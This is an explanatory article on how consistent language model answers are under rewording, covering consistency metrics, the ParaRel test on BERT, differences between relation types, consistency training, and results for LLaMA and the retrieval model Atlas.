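# Why some language model answers survive rewording and others do not

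## What it means for an answer to survive rewording, and how this is measured

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words come next or fill a gap. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. The text a person gives the model is called the prompt, and the model's answer can depend on the prompt's wording as well as its meaning. Suppose someone asks the same model for the capital of Scotland in five ways, including "What is the capital of Scotland?", "Which city is Scotland's capital?" and the unfinished sentence "The capital of Scotland is". The model answers "Edinburgh" four times and "London" once.

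Training does little to rule this out. A model usually first learns to predict text from a large corpus (pretraining), and its developer then trains it further to shape how it answers people (post-training). In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) pointed out that nothing in pretraining explicitly aims at consistency, meaning agreement among a model's answers to different wordings of one question. Pretraining had mostly failed to produce enough consistency in BERT and the related models they tested.

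Much of this research uses simple facts because they are easy to check. A factual triple expresses a fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Scotland, capital, Edinburgh). The relation type is the kind of link, such as capital or birthplace. A tester keeps the subject and relation fixed, rewords the sentence, and checks whether the model gives the same object. Elazar and colleagues use the example of the television series *Homeland*, with one sentence saying it "originally aired on" a network and another saying it "premiered on" one. If a model completes the two sentences with different networks, its answers contradict each other.

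The two sentences are paraphrases, meaning that they ask for the same thing. Researchers rarely require strict logical equivalence, and Elazar and colleagues use the looser term "quasi-paraphrase". They do require that the relation allow only one answer. For example, Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names Albania under one wording and Bulgaria under the other has made no mistake. Likewise, a city and the country it is in do not conflict as answers to where someone was born.

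### Scoring a set of answers

Pairwise consistency is the share of all pairs of paraphrases on which the model gives the same answer. With n wordings there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the five Scottish prompts make ten. The four "Edinburgh" answers form six matching pairs, while "London" differs from each of the other four. The score is therefore 60%, even though 80% of the answers are the same, so a pairwise score can easily look worse than it is. A three-to-two split would score 40%.

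Two further measures take correctness into account. Strict accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every wording tried, and any-wording accuracy is the share it answers correctly under at least one. The Scottish question counts toward any-wording accuracy but not strict accuracy. Accuracy on any single wording from the set always lies between the two. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Question, Different Answers* that the gap between them is often large, even in recent models.

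Both limits, strict accuracy and any-wording accuracy, also depend on the number of wordings. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues start from the chance that a model answers a given question correctly under a randomly chosen wording. If that chance is 80%, the model answers correctly under all five random wordings with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and under at least one with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%. Adding wordings can never raise strict accuracy or lower any-wording accuracy, so scores from five wordings are not comparable with scores from twelve.

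It is debatable whether a model knows an answer if it gets it right in only one of several wordings. Faghih and colleagues argue in *Same Question, Different Answers* that one success is good evidence of knowledge, because an open question has thousands of possible answers and a model is unlikely to guess the right one. This is reasonable for open questions but fails for questions with few options. A program that answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin would be right at least once in five wordings about 97% of the time.

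Pairwise consistency has a different weakness in that it ignores whether answers are correct. A model that answered "London" to every question would score 100%. Elazar and colleagues included a similar baseline that always gives the most common object for a relation, such as the same city for every birthplace. It was perfectly consistent and right about 23% of the time. Trained systems can also be consistent without being accurate. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) tested a simple classifier based only on which words and short phrases occur. On one two-choice task, it got the same result on every paraphrase of each problem, but its accuracy was 52%, about what guessing would give.

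Accuracy limits how brittle a model can look. If a model is right 95% of the time on each of two wordings, it is wrong on 5% of the questions under each. Even if the two sets of errors don't overlap, its correctness differs on at most 10% of questions. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) derived the general rule in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image-recognition networks with people. Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ must both be right or both be wrong on at least |p₁ + p₂ − 1| of the cases. At 60% accuracy on each wording, that minimum is only 20%.

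So a high consistency score may reflect little more than a high accuracy score. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes the usual correction, which subtracts the agreement that unrelated errors would produce and rescales what is left:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If errors on the two wordings were unrelated, a model with 95% accuracy on both would show 90.5% agreement (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), and a model with 60% accuracy would show 52%. Correcting for this chance agreement turns an observed agreement of 95% into 0.47 for the accurate model and 0.90 for the weak one. The corrected score is undefined for a model that makes no errors, because the formula then divides by zero.

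The 10% ceiling holds for two wordings and rises with more. With ten wordings, each answered with 95% accuracy, up to half of all questions could have at least one wrong answer. The newest models do better than this worst case. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that are easy for people, in groups of four closely related prompts. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. The prompts in a group are variants of a task, so the drop is not due to rewording alone. The test was also built from starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

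### Separating wording from difficulty

A model that scores 80% on a test might be unable to solve a fifth of the problems, or it might be able to solve all of them but fail on a fifth of the wordings. An ordinary test has only one wording per problem, so its score doesn't show which is true. To separate the two, Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 commonsense reasoning problems. In one task, the model reads that a woman is throwing a bowling ball down an alley, along with the guess that she is getting a strike. It must then decide whether a new sentence, such as "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first," strengthens or weakens the guess. The paraphrases in this task reword only the new sentence.

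Their measure, paraphrastic consistency, is the probability that the model is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. Let θ be the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, and let E stand for the average over all problems. Then

P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2·E[θ(1 − θ)]

The first term is the chance of two right answers, and the second is the chance of two wrong ones. The quantity θ(1 − θ) is the variance of correctness within one problem. It is zero when the model gets every paraphrase right or every one wrong, and largest when it gets half of them right.

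The law of total variance splits the variation in the model's results into two parts. The average variance within problems, E[θ(1 − θ)], comes from wording, and the variance of θ between problems comes from some problems being harder than others. Together they equal A(1 − A), where A is overall accuracy. If wording accounts for all of the variation, P_C takes its lowest possible value, 1 − 2A(1 − A).

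Srikanth and colleagues show three patterns that all have 80% accuracy. The figures below are for a version of these patterns with five problems and five wordings of each.

| Wordings answered correctly, problem by problem | Accuracy | P_C | Variation due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 0 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| 5, 5, 4, 4, 2 | 80% | 77.6% | 70% |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 80% | 68% | 100% |

In the first row, the model cannot solve the fifth problem. In the last row, it can solve every problem, and each of its errors depends on the phrasing.

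The last row repeats the Scottish case, with four right answers out of five, but gives 68% instead of the 60% from pairwise consistency. The result is higher because the formula treats the five wordings as a sample of all the wordings someone might have used, and allows the same wording to be drawn twice. A second difference matters more for open questions. If the model answers "London" under one wording and "Glasgow" under another, P_C counts this as agreement because both answers are wrong, while pairwise consistency counts it as disagreement because the answers differ.

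RoBERTa, a 2019 model that the team had trained further on each task, was about 85% accurate on one of the four sets of problems, with a P_C of 90%. The lowest possible P_C at that accuracy is 74%. By the formula, roughly 38% of the variation in its results comes from wording and the rest from difficulty. Measured consistency also depends on who writes the paraphrases. On three of the four sets, RoBERTa was more consistent on paraphrases written by software than on those written by people, and the human paraphrases differed more from the original in vocabulary and sentence structure. Many newer studies use paraphrases written by models, so they may understate how much wording matters for real users.

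### What can pass for brittleness

When a study separates the effect of wording from the effect of difficulty, it counts anything else that varies between paraphrases as an effect of wording. Three such factors are common, and a careful study has to account for each.

A paraphrase may change the meaning of the question. Srikanth and colleagues included a problem about a broken phone lanyard that "looked like it was ripped or torn". One worker's paraphrase said instead that the screen had wear and tear. One member of the team checked every paraphrase by hand and removed those that changed the meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* used a mostly automatic procedure. A model wrote the paraphrases, and a filter dropped those that shared too many words with the original. A model acting as judge then had to confirm that the two questions asked for the same thing, and a separate program had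 to find that each implied the other. Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and agreed with the procedure on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the test.

The few bad pairs that remain can matter a good deal for strong models. The team repeated the analysis on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a second model as an additional judge. The share of problems on which the original wording and the majority of paraphrases led to different results stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5 but fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Up to half of the better model's apparent brittleness may therefore have come from faulty paraphrases, although the stricter set also had slightly fewer wordings per problem.

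Answers also vary by chance. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and most services then pick at random among the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A tester can remove most of this variation by making the model take the most probable word every time. Some remains because the computation does not run identically each time. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs of one wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

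The better safeguard is to repeat identical prompts and compare how much the answers vary between repeats and between wordings. The same study did this with four models on three tests, using seven wordings per question and five random samples of each wording. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, two answers from the small open model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Correctness varied more between wordings than between repeats in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. In the exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left little room for correctness to vary.

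*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other text, treats agreement between identical prompts as a ceiling and measures how far rewording lowers agreement below it. Heavy random sampling lowers the ceiling, which shrinks the measured gap. Uncontrolled sampling therefore increases the raw disagreement between wordings but can hide the disagreement that rewording causes.

Finally, the marking itself may cause some of the variation. A rigid rule may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, and a new prompt can easily change the form. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions around each question. On a multiple-choice science test, they used an automatic rule that compared the probabilities of the answer options. Under this rule, the measured accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on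 the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model read the replies and judged whether their meaning was correct, the standard deviation dropped to half a percentage point. A good enough rule can also give steady results. For mathematics, one that recognised equivalent expressions was about as steady as the model judge.

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of how answers are marked. Their evidence supports this for average scores but is much weaker for individual questions. They also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, and the verdict was the same across all 12 versions for only 73% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. An average can stay the same while individual answers change, as long as gains and losses cancel out.

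In a multiple-choice test, a model may favour an option because its phrasing is familiar. To find out whether a model knows a fact "in any form", Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, write several versions of every option, right and wrong, and score each option by the version to which the model gives the highest probability. The method is fair for that purpose, but it is a poor way to look for brittleness, because a model that recognises the right answer in only one phrasing can get the same credit as a model that recognises it in all of them.

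## Relation type: BERT and the ParaRel test

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learns by filling gaps in text instead of continuing it. A tester can therefore ask it for a fact by leaving a blank where the object belongs, as in "Seinfeld originally aired on ___". BERT-large, the larger of its two standard versions, has about 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), very few by today's standards. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues used such blanks in ParaRel, the first large test of whether a model's facts survive rewording. ParaRel's scores are now out of date, but *Hallucination-R1* (2026) still deals with models that answer a question correctly and then fail on a paraphrase of it. ParaRel's lasting finding is that consistency differs enormously from one type of relation to another.

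### How the test works

ParaRel contains 328 patterns for 38 relation types. A pattern is a sentence with one slot for the subject and one for the object, such as "[X] was born in [Y]". Each relation has between 2 and 20 patterns, averaging 8.6. The team took some patterns from existing collections, found others by searching Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and object of a known fact, and wrote the rest. Two more experts then corrected the list. Finally, graduate students judged 156 supposed paraphrases and 61 control pairs with different meanings, and agreed with the team on 95.5% of the paraphrases and 98.3% of the controls. Most of the rewording is mild. In a sample of 100 pairs, 41 differed by a synonym (such as "died in" and "expired at") and 10 differed in tense.

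The facts come from T-REx, which matches entries in the Wikidata database to Wikipedia text. Models break text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and ParaRel includes only the 26,813 facts whose object is a single token for every model tested. This rule removes many longer and rarer names. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), a later test of factual knowledge, reports that a single-token rule would exclude about 30% of 194 country names for BERT and 88% for RoBERTa.

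A model may also fill a blank sensibly without stating the fact. "TV" fits the *Seinfeld* sentence, but it isn't a network. The team therefore made each model choose from a list of all the correct objects for that relation in the test. This makes the task easier, and free answers would probably have been less consistent. The consistency scores cover the 31 relations that should allow only one correct object.

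### What the test found

The table gives averages over the 31 relations for the best model and two of its rivals. The last row is the most-common-object baseline.

| Model | Pairwise consistency | Strict accuracy | Accuracy on one standard wording | Any-wording accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 61.1% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.3% | 22.5% | 43.2% | 60.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 52.1% | 23.8% | 41.7% | 58.8% |
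| Most common object | 100% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 23.2% |

BERT-large gave different answers on almost two fifths of the pairs of paraphrases. It answered correctly under at least one wording for about two thirds of the facts, but under all wordings for fewer than a third.

Consistency varied widely around these averages. BERT-large was 92% consistent on capital-of and 44% on owned-by, and the standard deviation across relations was 23 percentage points. Consistency also depended on the model, ranging from 52% to 90% on original-language.

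Models were more consistent about facts they could get right. When at least one pattern drew the correct object from BERT-large, 65.2% of pairs agreed, compared with 48.1% when no pattern did. About a third of pairs therefore disagreed even when BERT-large could supply the right answer. The correlation between accuracy and consistency ranged from 0.67 for RoBERTa-base to 0.82 for BERT-large. Very high accuracy forces answers to agree, but BERT-large's average accuracy of 48% would be possible with no agreement at all, so the correlation isn't purely a result of arithmetic.

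Agreement across wordings is useful evidence that an answer is right, even for models that are much better than BERT. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested BERT, its relatives and several newer models on 60 relations with five wordings each. They compared two estimates of a model's confidence. The first was the probability that the model gives its answer under a single wording. The second averaged this probability over all five wordings, counting a wording as zero if it produced a different answer. For BERT-large, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 45 percentage points with the first estimate and 20 with the second. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, the gap fell from 9 points to 5.

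Consistency can also rise as knowledge falls. Elazar and colleagues tested versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. The versions trained on 10 million and 100 million tokens were about 30% consistent, and the one trained on a billion was 51% consistent. But a version trained on only 1 million tokens was 37% consistent, though it was only 11% accurate. That version had far fewer parameters, so the amount of text may not explain its higher consistency.

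Even small changes of wording could change BERT-large's answer. The model was consistent on 67.5% of pattern pairs that had the same main words but different sentence structure. When the structure linking subject and object was also the same, leaving only differences such as tense or word order, consistency was 78.7%. Both figures are above the overall 61.1%, as expected for milder rewording, but the three sets contain different patterns and are not strictly comparable. The 78.7% figure is perhaps more surprising, because it means that the model's answers differed on more than a fifth of pairs, over changes as slight as "is developed by" to "was developed by".

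### Why some relations do better than others

Elazar and colleagues left the causes of inconsistency to future work. Possible explanations include the spread of candidate answers, the vagueness of some relations and the regularity of the facts. Researchers have tested some of these much more than others.

Guesses agree by chance more often when the list of candidate answers is short. The list for located-in-continent has five entries, so two random guesses would match 20% of the time. Chance agreement is higher if some answers are much more common than others. Wiland and colleagues found that "Antarctica" is the correct answer for 72% of the continent facts in the source data, because many of the places are small Antarctic islands. If two unrelated guesses each followed those frequencies, both would be "Antarctica" 52% of the time (0.72 × 0.72).

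BERT does guess in roughly this way. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second set of facts in which every object of a relation is equally common. BERT-large's five most frequent answers for each relation still covered 52% of these facts on average, although the five most common correct answers covered less than 8%. Its accuracy was 16.5%, compared with 30.4% on the original facts. The researchers then blanked out the subject as well, leaving sentences like "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the model's answers to these sentences correlated above 0.6 with its answers to the full ones.

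So a wording biases a model toward certain answers, whatever the subject. *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) reports a case in which a bias toward "Christian" kept a model from giving the correct answer, "Muslim", until the researchers corrected for it. A model that has learned few facts will still look consistent if all the wordings of a relation bias it toward the same answer. Wordings that bias it toward different answers will make it look inconsistent even about facts it has learned. This could plausibly explain much of the variation, but both studies measured accuracy, and neither checked whether skewed relations are more or less consistent. It also cannot explain the best result, capital-of, because each capital belongs to one country or region, which leaves no common answer for a model to default to.

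Some relations are vague enough that two different answers can both be right. For born-in, the candidates include both Glasgow and Scotland, and a switch between them counts as a disagreement. In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found that BERT-large was 51% consistent on 12 relations with overlapping candidates and 67% on 18 without. Consistency varies so much within each group that the gap is only about twice its standard error. The groups also differ in subject matter, since seven of the 12 relations with overlap ask for places. Overlap probably lowers the scores, but by an uncertain amount. Awkward sentences and clues in the subject's name (as when the model is asked who makes the Nokia N9) also affected the scores.

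Owned-by is not among the 12 overlapping relations, so overlap does not explain its 44%. The training text may contain conflicting statements about ownership, because owners change and a company can own something through a subsidiary, but this is conjecture. Hagström and colleagues found facts in ParaRel with more than one listed answer, such as a games console prototype produced by both Sony and Nintendo. In official-language, 280 of the 900 entries had this problem. They removed all such facts and dropped the official-language relation, but BERT-large still scored 60%, so these errors had little effect on the average.

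Regular facts may also be easier to learn. A model trained on text about many birds can infer that a sparrow flies, but it has to learn separately that a penguin dives. In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) tested this with a one-layer BERT too small to store every fact. They trained it from scratch on invented facts about invented entities. Some facts followed a schema, with a group of 250 entities sharing a pool of ten attributes. Others were exceptions, with an attribute chosen at random.

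When each fact occurred once, the model memorised all the regular facts and about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception occurred ten times, the model learned all the exceptions, but its accuracy on the regular facts dropped to about 90% because both kinds of fact shared the model's limited space.

This is a clean result about memorisation, but it bears only indirectly on ParaRel. The invented text expressed each relation in only one way, so the experiment could not test rewording. Regularity also explains capital-of poorly. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France doesn't help you work out the capital of Uganda, so by this theory capitals should be hard.

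Repetition is a better candidate explanation. The same researchers tested ordinary BERT-large and RoBERTa-large on relations that can be stated in either direction, and reported the more consistent model for each relation. For capitals, 59 of 60 predictions were consistent across both directions, such as "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta". For comparisons of which of two countries is larger, only 54 of 153 were consistent. A Google search found 54,800 pages with the first Jakarta sentence and 1,290 with the second, whereas encyclopedia articles about a country rarely list the countries smaller than it. Kassner and colleagues caution that nobody can tell from such data whether a model has learned a rule or memorised both sentences.

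Another possibility is that BERT's answers about capitals depend almost entirely on the subject. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated how much BERT's chance of giving an object as its answer rises because that object is the one that most often shares a sentence with the subject in the training text. They made a similar estimate for the object that most often appears with each pattern. For capital-of, the estimated increase was 58 percentage points for the subject's most frequent object and 0.4 for the pattern's, averaged over 25 BERT models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the training text. For member-of and musical genre, the increase for the pattern's most frequent object was about 50 points.

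If a model's answer depends only on the subject, rewording the rest of the sentence cannot change the answer. That would explain the 92%. In one of the study's examples, the answer to "Paris is not the capital of ___" was also "France". Some of BERT's consistency on capitals may come from ignoring the wording, even when it reverses the meaning.

The team estimated these effects from existing models and text without retraining anything, which assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the word counts and the answers. They also did not measure consistency, and a strong effect from the subject doesn't guarantee it. The effect for manufacturer was as large as for capital-of, yet in the 2021 study BERT-large named Nissan as the company that "produced" the Nissan Livina Geniss and Renault as the company that "created" it.

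### The model's internal states

A model turns each sentence into long lists of numbers (vectors) before it produces an answer. If BERT stored facts separately from phrasing, the vectors for "The capital of Wales is ___" and "Wales's capital, ___" should be close together and far from the vectors for France. Elazar and colleagues took the vector at the blank from BERT's last layer for each sentence and grouped these vectors with a clustering algorithm. The clusters mostly grouped sentences by phrasing instead of by subject, even for capitals, where BERT's answers were highly consistent.

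The correlation between clustering by pattern and consistency was close to zero, although one might expect the relations with the strongest clustering to be the least consistent. The exception was a version of BERT-large that hides whole words during training, with a correlation of about 0.4. The correlation was probably weak in the other models because the distance between vectors reflects every difference between them, while the choice of answer depends on only some of those differences. Two vectors can be far apart because one sentence is longer or in a different tense, and the model can still score "Cardiff" highest for both.

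A measure tied more closely to the answer correlates better with consistency. *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) applied ParaRel to versions of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. It measured how readily individual layers yield the answer, and in several middle layers this measure had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.94 with consistency.

### Training a model to agree with itself

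Since ordinary training does not aim at consistency, Elazar and colleagues added a step that does. They filled every pattern of a relation with the same subject and had BERT-base, the smaller version, assign a probability to each candidate answer. They then penalised differences between the resulting distributions. They compared whole distributions because the top answer changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution Q is from another distribution P:

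D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

where the sum runs over all candidate answers a. It depends on which distribution comes first, so the team added both directions. For patterns n and m with distributions Qₙ and Qₘ, the consistency loss is

L_C = Σ [D(Qₙ‖Qₘ) + D(Qₘ‖Qₙ)], summed over all pairs of patterns

Suppose the model assigns 90% to Showtime and 10% to HBO under one wording, but 50% to each under another. With natural logarithms, the pair adds about 0.88 to the loss, while identical distributions add nothing. The full training objective was λ·L_C + L_M, where L_M is BERT's usual gap-filling loss, computed on the ParaRel patterns, and λ sets the balance between the two.

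The team trained on three relations, used three more to choose settings and tested on the remaining 25. The table also includes versions trained without one of the two losses.

| Further training of BERT-base | Consistency | Accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Both losses | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Gap-filling loss only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |

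The improvement carried over to relations that the extra training had not covered, which suggests that BERT learned something about paraphrase in general. But the gain of 5.8 points is modest, and nearly half of it came from more training on sentences of this type, without the consistency loss. After further training for reading comprehension, the improved model handled paraphrased questions no better than ordinary BERT did.

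The last row of the table shows the risk of pursuing consistency for its own sake. When training did not reward correct answers, BERT became far more consistent but lost most of its factual knowledge. Its accuracy fell below the 24.4% that the most-common-object baseline scores on these relations.

### Other languages

In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) used machine translation to extend ParaRel to 45 other languages. Native speakers reviewed half of the patterns in 11 languages, rejected about 16% of those and amended another 20%. The corrections barely changed the consistency scores, so poor translation is probably not the main influence on the scores. Multilingual BERT was as consistent in English as the original BERT (53% for both in this version of the test). But across all the languages, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual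 relative of RoBERTa, each averaged only 43%.

Japanese stood out with 52% consistency, but multilingual BERT was right only 15% of the time in Japanese and often repeated the same common wrong answer. When Fierro and Søgaard counted only pairs in which both answers were the same and correct, Japanese scored 10% and English 28%.

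## Model size and retrieval: LLaMA and Atlas on the same facts

BERT was small and answered only from what it had learned in training. In 2023, Hagström and colleagues used ParaRel to test two possible remedies for its inconsistency: a larger model and a model that looks facts up. The larger model was LLaMA, which Meta released that year in sizes of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The other was Atlas, a far smaller model that searches Wikipedia before it answers. These models and their scores are now dated, but the Atlas experiments still help explain when retrieval makes answers more consistent across rewordings.

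The team's cleaned version of ParaRel has 30 relations and 21,830 facts, and each model again had to choose from a fixed list of answers. LLaMA continues text instead of filling blanks, so the team computed the probability of each listed answer under the model and took the most probable one as its choice.

| Model | Parameters | Pairwise consistency | Accuracy on one standard wording | Strict accuracy |
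|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 340 million | 60% | 48% | 29% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 68% | 70% | 39% |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | 70% | 75% | 42% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 71% | 75% | 43% |
| Atlas-base without retrieval | 330 million | 60% | 41% | 24% |
| Atlas-base | 330 million | 74% | 80% | 42% |
| Atlas-large | 880 million | 77% | 81% | 47% |

### What size added

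From the smallest LLaMA model to the largest, accuracy rose by 8 points and consistency by 4. The number of parameters grew about ninefold, or a little over three doublings, so each doubling added slightly more than one point of consistency on average.

The standard deviation across relations was 16 to 18 points at every model size, about four times the total gain from increasing size. The type of fact therefore mattered much more than the size of the model. The gain could still be real, because all four models answered the same questions and the score rose with each increase in size. But the averages can't show how reliable the gain is, because that depends on how much it varied from relation to relation.

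Larger LLaMA models got more facts right, and their consistency improved mostly on facts they answered correctly under at least one wording. On those facts, consistency rose from 69% in the smallest model to 73% in the largest. On the rest, it rose from 48% to 50% and stopped rising at 13 billion parameters.

Size helps in most newer comparisons, including Faghih and colleagues' comparison of six sizes of Qwen 3 and the comparison of 50 open models by Qin, Wang and colleagues in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026). One exception is a test of Meta's Llama-2-chat cited in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). The standard deviation of scores across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion, even though the average score improved.

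### How looking up a passage can steady an answer

Atlas has two parts. The retriever turns the query into a vector, compares it with the vectors of Wikipedia passages and picks the 20 closest. The reader, a language model based on Google's T5, receives the query with those passages and fills in the answer.

Hagström and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Scottish painter Anne Redpath. A model might complete "Anne Redpath passed away in" with Edinburgh and "Anne Redpath's life ended in" with London. Without retrieval, the answer depends only on the sentence and the model's parameters, so rewording the sentence can easily change the answer. Both sentences contain her name and refer to her death, so a retriever should fetch the same passage about her for each. If the model takes the place of death from that passage, it should give the same answer to both.

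This reasoning makes two assumptions. Let F be the fact, T the wording, R the retrieved passages and O the answer. Then

R ⊥ T | F  and  O ⊥ T | R, F

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". In words, the wording must not affect which passages the retriever fetches for a given fact, and it must not affect the answer that the reader gives from those passages. A model that met both conditions would be perfectly consistent.

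Atlas-base fell well short of that at 74%, but without retrieval the same model scored only 60%. That comparison is a little unfair, because Atlas had learned to work with retrieved passages. However, T5-base, the model Atlas-base was built from, scored 59%, and BERT-large scored 60%. Compared with all three baselines, retrieval appears to have added about 14 points.

Atlas-base was more consistent and more accurate than the largest LLaMA, which has nearly 200 times as many parameters, though LLaMA was a point ahead on strict accuracy. The test suited Atlas because the facts came from a collection matched to Wikipedia text, and Atlas searched a 2017 copy of Wikipedia chosen to fit the date of the facts. LLaMA had to rely on what it had learned from much more mixed text. A system that searches a less suitable collection would probably gain less from retrieval.

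### Where retrieval still fails

Wording affected which passages Atlas retrieved. Two wordings of the same fact shared 51% of their passages on average, or 58% if passages from the same Wikipedia article count as matching. For queries about different subjects, the overlap was about 1%. The retrieved content was probably more similar than the 51% figure suggests, because two different passages can state the same fact. Overlap correlated only weakly (0.16) with whether the answers agreed.

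To find out how much the passages mattered, Hagström and colleagues gave the reader identical passages for every wording of a fact. They tried three kinds of passages. For the question of where the German town of Eibenstock is, for example, they used passages retrieved for one of the question's wordings, passages retrieved for a different place (Glencree), and a set of random passages.

| Passages given to Atlas-base | Pairwise consistency | Accuracy | Strict accuracy |
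|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched separately for each wording | 74% | 80% | 42% |
| Same relevant passages for all wordings | 79% | 80% | 48% |
| Same passages about another subject | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Same random passages | 58% | 42% | 22% |

When paraphrased queries were given the same relevant passages, consistency rose by 5 points. Since 26% of pairs had disagreed before, differences in retrieval account for only about a fifth of the disagreement. The rest remained even when the reader had the same passages, so its answers still depended on how the query was phrased.

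The irrelevant passages were just as uniform, but with them consistency and accuracy fell back to about what Atlas-base scored with no passages. The reader probably largely ignored passages that didn't fit the question and relied on what it had learned in training. If it had copied a place name from whatever it received, its answers about Eibenstock would have been wrong but perfectly consistent.

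The reader also sometimes departed from relevant passages. The team ranked the candidate answers by how often each occurred in the retrieved text, from 0 for the most frequent to 1 for the least. If Norway occurred seven times, Singapore five times and Canada twice, the answer "Singapore" would have a rank of 0.5. Atlas-base's answers had an average rank of 0.06 when two wordings agreed and 0.19 when they didn't, so disagreement was more common when the reader chose an answer that appeared less often in the text. However, the correct answer also ranked lower when the wordings disagreed (0.13 compared with 0.05), which may be partly because the retriever found worse passages for some facts.

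In a more recent experiment, retrieval accounted for more of the inconsistency. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B with five Wikipedia extracts per question and used a model to judge whether two answers conveyed the same information. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, consistency was 77.8% when the system retrieved extracts separately for each wording and 88.5% when it used one set for all wordings. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several pieces of evidence, it rose from 48.2% to 69.7%. Across six sets of questions, sharing the extracts reduced inconsistency by between a quarter and a half, but the model still sometimes gave different answers to different wordings.

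### How much of the brittleness came from the test

ParaRel fills fixed templates with names from a database, which can distort its scores in either direction. Hagström and colleagues looked for three such effects.

Overlapping answers, such as Glasgow and Scotland for a birthplace, seem to have mattered less here than for BERT-large. The largest LLaMA was 67% consistent on the 12 relations with such answers and 74% on the other 18. The gap was smaller for Atlas-base, at 73% and 75%, perhaps because the retrieved text often favoured one of the two names. Overlap therefore can't explain most of either model's inconsistency.

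Awkward sentences made a larger difference. Some templates read badly with any answer, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh" or "is France citizen". In the six relations with such templates, the largest LLaMA was 77% consistent when both sentences in a pair were idiomatic and 62% when one was awkward. Atlas-base fell from 83% to 68%. The study also reports very low averages for pairs of two awkward sentences, but these are hard to trust because their standard deviation is about 0.7, which is impossible for six scores between 0 and 1. One of the six relations has only one awkward template and therefore no such pair, so a placeholder for the missing score may have distorted the average.

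In other cases, the answer itself is awkward. ParaRel lists "Sun" instead of "the Sun", which gives "Solar Mass is named after Sun". In the three relations with many such answers, the largest LLaMA was 43% consistent on the affected facts and 68% on the rest, and the smallest did about as badly as the largest on the affected facts. The scoring method probably contributes to this because it uses the probability of one exact string, so a model that gives "the Sun" a high probability gets little credit for it. Larger models also have this kind of problem. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* found that Qwen2.5-72B's scores on a science test differed by 4.4 points between English and Spanish, and that the gap shrank to 1.9 points when the scoring allowed several phrasings of each option.

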